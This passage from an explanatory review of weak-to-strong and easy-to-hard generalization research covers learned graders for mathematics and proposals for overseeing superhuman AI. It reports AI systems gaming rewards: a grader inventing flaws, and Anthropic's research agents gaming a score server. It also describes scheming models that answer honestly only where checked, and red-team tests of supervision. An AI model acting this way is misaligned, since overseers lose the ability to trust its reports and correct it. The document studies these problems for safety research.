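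The grader itself contributed even less on hard problems. PPO on easy questions with known answers needs no grader, and when the hard questions and the grader were added, the model solved only two more hard problems with either collection. Another method, iterative direct preference optimization, trains a model to favour the better of two of its own solutions. With MetaMath, it reached the same 34.0% overall and 16.0% on hard problems without any hard questions. When Sun and colleagues added hard questions to that method, accuracy on hard problems fell to 10.7%.

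Accuracy on hard problems was also lower when PPO had the correct answers to the hard questions, and *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* found a similar drop after training on all levels. The easy-trained grader therefore beat training with more answers in this comparison, but partly because the alternative was weak. *OMEGA* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning on easy mathematics problems helped with somewhat harder ones, but the gains levelled off as complexity rose.

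The way Sun and colleagues chose models also casts doubt on the small gains on hard problems. For every reinforcement learning method, they reported the checkpoint, or saved version of the model, that did best on the 500 validation problems. Those problems came from all five levels, so correct answers to hard problems influenced the choice of checkpoint, although none were used in training. Choosing a checkpoint uses far less information from those answers than training on them would, but it could easily account for a difference of three problems. People who can't grade the hard problems couldn't choose a checkpoint this way, so validating on levels 1 to 3 alone would have been a stricter test.

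The re-ranking results therefore support the paper's idea much better than the reinforcement learning results do. The two sets of results are compatible, because voting can succeed even when only a minority of many samples have the right answer, while the reinforcement learning scores count one answer per problem. The grader could identify some good solutions to hard problems, but training on its scores did little to make the model produce them on the first attempt.

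### Learned graders on harder mathematics

MATH no longer distinguishes the best models. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led with 96.4% on Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a leaderboard based on 500 MATH problems. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models and warns that models may have seen the problems in pretraining.

When a problem's final answer is known, developers can reward the model for matching it instead of using a learned grader. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with such checkable rewards as a dominant way to train models in mathematics. It also notes that in the common version, which compares several attempts at the same problem, the model learns nothing if every attempt fails. The paper proposes breaking a hard problem into subproblems with checkable answers, but this requires an expert's solution to the hard problem.

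Learned graders matter more for proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a grader to predict the scores and list each proof's flaws. At first the grader could earn full reward by predicting the right score while inventing flaws, so they trained another model to check that the flaws were real. They then used the grader's scores as the reward when training a model to write proofs.

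As that model improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the grader had to improve too. Shao and colleagues ran the grader many times on each new proof and checked the flaws it reported. A proof got the lowest score that any review gave it if enough of the reviews giving that score held up, and it got a 1 if no review found a real flaw. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human labels entirely. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. This result is far stronger than the 2024 one, and the grader again judged work that people had not labelled. But the first human labels already covered olympiad problems, so the result does not show that labels for easy problems are enough.

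Other graders have done badly on proofs at this level. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that leading models wrote for recent competition problems. One open step grader scored 78.3 at finding the first error on an older, easier benchmark but 37.3 on this one, where random guessing would give 50. The weaker graders accepted almost every step. In one case, a grader accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only one input. A proof like this can leave something out even when each line looks sound, which is a problem for the idea that hard solutions are just longer chains of easy steps.

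Pandit and colleagues also tested whether judging is easier than solving. They had three leading models mark the steps of their own solutions. The share of steps the models marked correctly was usually higher than the share they had gotten right when solving. This only modestly supports the claim, because a model could make the two shares equal by approving every step. Models that were better at solving hard problems also tended to be better at finding errors, so a grader may need considerable skill.

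Sun and colleagues had named the Millennium Prize Problems as examples of problems without known solutions. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result using formal proof checkers, which test every logical step, rather than a learned grader.

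## Whether the results bear on supervising AI that exceeds human ability

In all these experiments, the researchers had correct answers or could find experts to judge the model's work. People supervising a superhuman model would often have neither, and researchers disagree about how much the results apply to that situation. That depends largely on whether the model already has the skill its supervisors want and whether it is trying to deceive them.

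### Skills the model already has

Hase and colleagues concluded in 2024 that scalable oversight may be easier than researchers had thought, and Peter Hase explained why in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024). Developers can supervise a model on some tasks but not on others, and they need to know how well this partial supervision has worked before they deploy the model. It would be reassuring if easy examples brought 95% of the benefit of full supervision, but if they brought only half, developers may not want the model to act where nobody can check it.

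Filan objected that people will want AI to do things it has not already learned to do. If easy examples work only because the model learned the hard material in pretraining, the experiments may not represent that situation. But this could also be encouraging, since models would then have many abilities they don't show and would need little help to use them. Hase replied that each reading fits a different use. When a model is very capable and can probably do the task, people need only steer it, and the results are promising. When the task is truly new, older research is more relevant, and in that research neural networks often failed to combine familiar skills in unfamiliar ways. Hase suspected that pretraining now supplies more of the necessary component skills.

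This reply is fair and covers a lot of useful work. A supervisor who knows no chemistry could benefit from a model that has read every chemistry textbook. The reply applies less to work that nobody has done before. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis was new, but the Lean and Mathlib communities could certify it with formal proof checkers. No such checker exists for a business strategy or a safety assessment.

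Filan also asked whether results about biology and mathematics apply to values. Knowing biology helps a model predict text, but it is less clear that training makes a model reliably act on human values. It might cooperate only as long as that serves some other goal. Hase agreed that results for values could be worse for this reason, and wanted experiments in which people give a model partial supervision about what is harmful and then carefully check its behaviour in new situations. The poor 2023 results on reward modelling are not encouraging on this question.

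Hase's comparison of the two kinds of training suggests that supervisors who know which questions they can answer should label only those. That would be easy-to-hard training, while guessing at the rest as well would make it weak-to-strong training. Hase thought the results looked better with clean labels on easy questions. His team could also train on such labels for as long as it liked without hurting performance on hard questions, whereas the weak-to-strong students did best when training stopped early. The advice has limits, because Kordi and colleagues found poor transfer across large gaps in difficulty, and Canavan and colleagues found classifiers that tracked something other than truth.

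### Strengthening the supervisor as well

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023), Jan Leike, a co-author of OpenAI's 2023 paper, proposed supplementing weak-to-strong generalization with methods that strengthen the supervisor, rather than relying on generalization alone. For example, people could compare answers with the help of an AI assistant that points out flaws, and developers could then use the best weak-to-strong method to train a strong reward model on those comparisons. The assistant would reduce errors in the labels, and the reward model would have to generalize correctly despite the errors that remained.

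Leike wrote that using weak-to-strong generalization on tasks without ground truth requires, to some extent, a "leap of faith on generalization", and that he was personally "not a fan". Developers might have plenty of evidence from other tasks, and they could check a few cases at great expense. But a superhuman model would probably detect when nobody could check its work, and that would be a natural time for it to act against its supervisors.

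He therefore suggested using the method for validation too. Developers could train a model with assisted human judgement, then compare its claims with those of a copy trained by weak-to-strong methods. They could also ask the same question in different ways, or compare the model's answer to a whole task with its answers to the parts. Each added check makes lying harder, and with enough checks, lying successfully would take more ability than the model has. This argument is good against a model that lies inconsistently, but weaker against an error that all the checks share, which is quite possible when copies of one model do the checking.

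Leike also aimed to supervise only models up to about four orders of magnitude of effective pretraining compute beyond human level, rather than any possible superintelligence. Those models could then do the research needed to align stronger ones. He roughly guessed that plain weak-to-strong training might cover one of the four orders of magnitude, and that one or two more might be covered because judging work is easier than doing it. Methods that strengthen the supervisor would have to cover the rest. The estimate for judging is doubtful for the hardest work, since Pandit and colleagues found only modest support for it on competition mathematics.

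Ansh Radhakrishnan, writing on the Alignment Forum in December 2023 with substantial help from Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, wanted researchers to go further and treat the two approaches as one research direction. Both try to train a model well when people have trouble evaluating its work, so researchers can use the same test for both. Experimenters withhold the correct answers in some field, let developers combine any methods to maximize performance, and compare the results with the answers. A weak-to-strong method that performs worse than a simple AI critic in such a test has little value, even if its PGR is high.

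The GPT-2-level teachers used in 2023 could label examples but were far too weak to use a critique or judge a debate. Radhakrishnan accepted that researchers might therefore have to study the approaches in somewhat different settings for a while, but thought they should treat them as a single approach by the time models became dangerous.

### Hard fields that people can check

Radhakrishnan also questioned whether transfer from easy problems to hard ones is the right thing to hope for. Fields in which people can check AI's work may be as hard as those in which they can't. Designing secure cryptography, for example, may be as hard as alignment research, but people have put far more work into cryptography and so have a better idea of what good work looks like. Developers could train a model on hard fields with reliable supervision and hope that what it learns carries over to alignment research.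 They could also test the exact model they plan to deploy on a similar field where they know the answers.

Radhakrishnan expected transfer between fields to be easier than transfer from easy to hard problems, and probably enough for the first AI systems with transformative effects. Later systems would need both kinds of transfer. The argument also depends on the fields being reasonably similar, as cryptography is to other parts of computer science. Radhakrishnan conceded that a jump from cryptography to population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes with different numbers of people, would probably be harder than a jump in difficulty.

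Later experiments give this proposal limited support. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) compared reinforcement learning that rewards checkable answers with reinforcement learning that uses a reward model. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved performance in mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with a checker. But with a checker, gains on open-ended tasks levelled off whatever the prompts were, and further improvement required a reward model. This weakens the hope that training on checkable tasks will produce good judgement on other tasks. However, the models wrote single answers without extended reasoning, so the result may not hold for agents doing long research tasks.

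Transfer can fail even between much more similar datasets. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained weak-to-strong reward models on one set of human preferences and tested them on other sets about the same broad quality, such as harmlessness. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset it had trained on, but by only 0.52 on another. They then added a penalty that kept the student's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model, which usually helped. But one student trained this way on a helpfulness dataset beat its teacher by 4.69 points on a second such dataset and fell 2.61 points short on a third. These students learned from weak labels, while Radhakrishnan proposed strong ones, so the experiment bears only indirectly on that plan, though it does show that two datasets in the same field can differ enough for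 transfer to fail.

### Models that deceive their supervisors

All of these proposals are harder to assess if the model is scheming, meaning that it deliberately works against its supervisors while appearing to cooperate. Radhakrishnan proposed a separate test for this case. One team designs a supervision method, and another produces copies of the model that try to undermine it. The first team must then show that its method still works when it uses those copies.

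The test may be too harsh for many weak-to-strong methods. Some of them read the model's internal activations, so the attacking team would have to be allowed to alter those activations, perhaps in ways that no real scheming model could. A method that failed the test might therefore still work in practice. But without such a test, Radhakrishnan saw no clear way to become confident that weak-to-strong methods would work on scheming models, though this did not seem fatal. A commenter on the post predicted that no weak-to-strong method could do well on such a test, but that some methods that strengthen the supervisor could.

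The salience explanation shows why, because it relies on the student being inclined towards the right answer, and a scheming model may not be. The model may know the right answer and also know that its supervisor doesn't, so it can answer honestly where people can check and falsely elsewhere. Training on hard but checkable fields such as cryptography does not remove the problem, because the model can probably tell them from alignment research. The available reply is to make sure that the model isn't scheming before relying on generalization, but this requires some other method to detect scheming.

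### A technique or a model of the problem

It is also unclear whether weak-to-strong generalization is a technique at all. Burns and colleagues introduced it as an analogy, which would make it a model of the problem on which researchers can try out methods. But Leike and Radhakrishnan both discussed it as a method to combine with others, and it is not obvious what the method consists of. If a strong model isn't deceiving anyone, developers might have no reason to have a weaker model label the data instead.

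It seems sensible to use "weak-to-strong generalization" for both a phenomenon and the research area that studies it. The phenomenon is that a strong student sometimes learns what its weak teacher was trying to demonstrate, despite the teacher's mistakes. An alignment technique could use this phenomenon by specifying how people give demonstrations and how the student trains on them. People would eventually replace the weak teacher, although a weaker AI that they trust might still supply some of the labels.

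The analogy is least clear for preferences. A student that copies its teacher's factual mistakes has generalized badly, but people may want a future AI system to copy their preferences. The usual response is that people can know what outcome they want and still misjudge which action will bring it about, so they need a system that keeps their aims but corrects their judgement. PGR does not separate mistakes about aims from mistakes in judgement, because it counts every departure from ground truth in the same way.

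For some questions there may be no usable ground truth. OpenAI's 2023 plan assumed that developers could align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling hard philosophical questions about human values. One objection is that the AI researcher would probably have to settle some of these questions itself, and nobody would know whether it had succeeded. Restricting it to goals that few people dispute, such as curing diseases, is reasonable for much scientific work, but this only postpones the difficulty if people also dispute what a safe and well-aligned system should do.

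### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic made the most direct attempt to use the 2023 setup to make progress on oversight. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, asked AI agents to find better weak-to-strong methods. The teacher and student were Qwen models with half a billion and four billion parameters, respectively, and the main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

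Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. One of the four trained the student to write critiques that help the teacher, so the comparison included a method for strengthening the supervisor, as Radhakrishnan had recommended. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague research direction, then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline.

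One successful method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher as an unreliable witness. It asks the untrained student which reply it prefers, estimates how often the teacher is wrong on comparisons of that kind, and combines the two by Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B and is right 60% of the time on such comparisons. The probability that A is better is then

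$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61$$

so the student trains on a label that leans towards A, against the teacher. The improved student then helps to re-estimate the teacher's errors, and the process repeats. Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal representation, partly by checking whether similar examples had the same label. That resembles the neighbour condition in the theory of Lang and colleagues.

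Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to judging whether solutions to mathematics and code problems were correct, changing only the methods' settings. Anthropic reported that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, with the code score still about twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much weaker on code.

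The trial on a production model was less successful. Wen and colleagues used the unreliable-witness method to train Claude Sonnet 4 on a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attributed this to the untrained model's preferences between replies being too weak to correct the labels. In the example above, if the student had no preference between A and B, the calculation would give A a probability of 0.4, and the result would match the teacher's label. The researchers suspected that they had failed to elicit Sonnet 4's knowledge because they had it answer "A" or "B" at once, without reasoning first. This is plausible but untested. They also warned that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and datasets used to develop them.

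### What a PGR of 0.97 shows

The agents had no correct labels in their workspaces, but a server that held those labels returned a PGR score whenever they submitted predictions. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that because the agents could submit as often as they liked, they were also using the test data to guide their search. The agents also gamed the score in ways the researchers had not foreseen. Anthropic detected and disqualified those entries.

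The 0.97 shows that a search guided by ground truth can find a method that recovers nearly all of the student's ability from weak labels. Supervisors of a superhuman model would have no ground truth to guide such a search. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence for their situation, because the agents developed the method on chat data. But the results on code and Sonnet 4 suggest that it would be hard to predict where a method will work, and EleutherAI had already concluded that someone must check each student.

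A high PGR can also mean very little when the gap is small. In one experiment by Le and colleagues, a student had a PGR of 1,537.5% on the dataset it had trained on, presumably because its teacher and its ceiling were almost equal. Its transfer to another dataset was negative.

Anthropic hoped that weak-to-strong methods that work across many fields could eventually train automated researchers to judge "fuzzier" work, such as whether a research project is well planned. This would again rely on generalization where nobody has the answers. Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), had the agents work on benchmarks for problems such as hallucination and power-seeking, then tested their fixes on different data and in open-ended conversations, where an AI auditor invented new scenarios. This makes it harder to succeed by exploiting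 one dataset, but the tests were designed to cover the same cause of failure as the training, and researchers had to know beforehand how to measure the failure.

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike still considered the harder problem unsolved and reported little progress on hard tasks that lack clear criteria for success. But he argued that people need a trustworthy AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research, and don't have to supervise a superintelligence directly. People would be able to read and understand that system's work. He reasoned that if humans could in principle work out how to align a superintelligence, the system could too.

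In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argued that readable work can mislead its readers even if the AI that produced it isn't scheming. Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Copies of one model may also share a false assumption, so ten experiments that seem to confirm one another may provide little more evidence than one. Later work corrects such errors in most sciences, but in alignment the correction might come only after developers had deployed a dangerous system. They also noted that developers who train AI researchers on easier tasks and rely on generalization have to predict how well it will work, since they can't measure performance on the tasks that matter.
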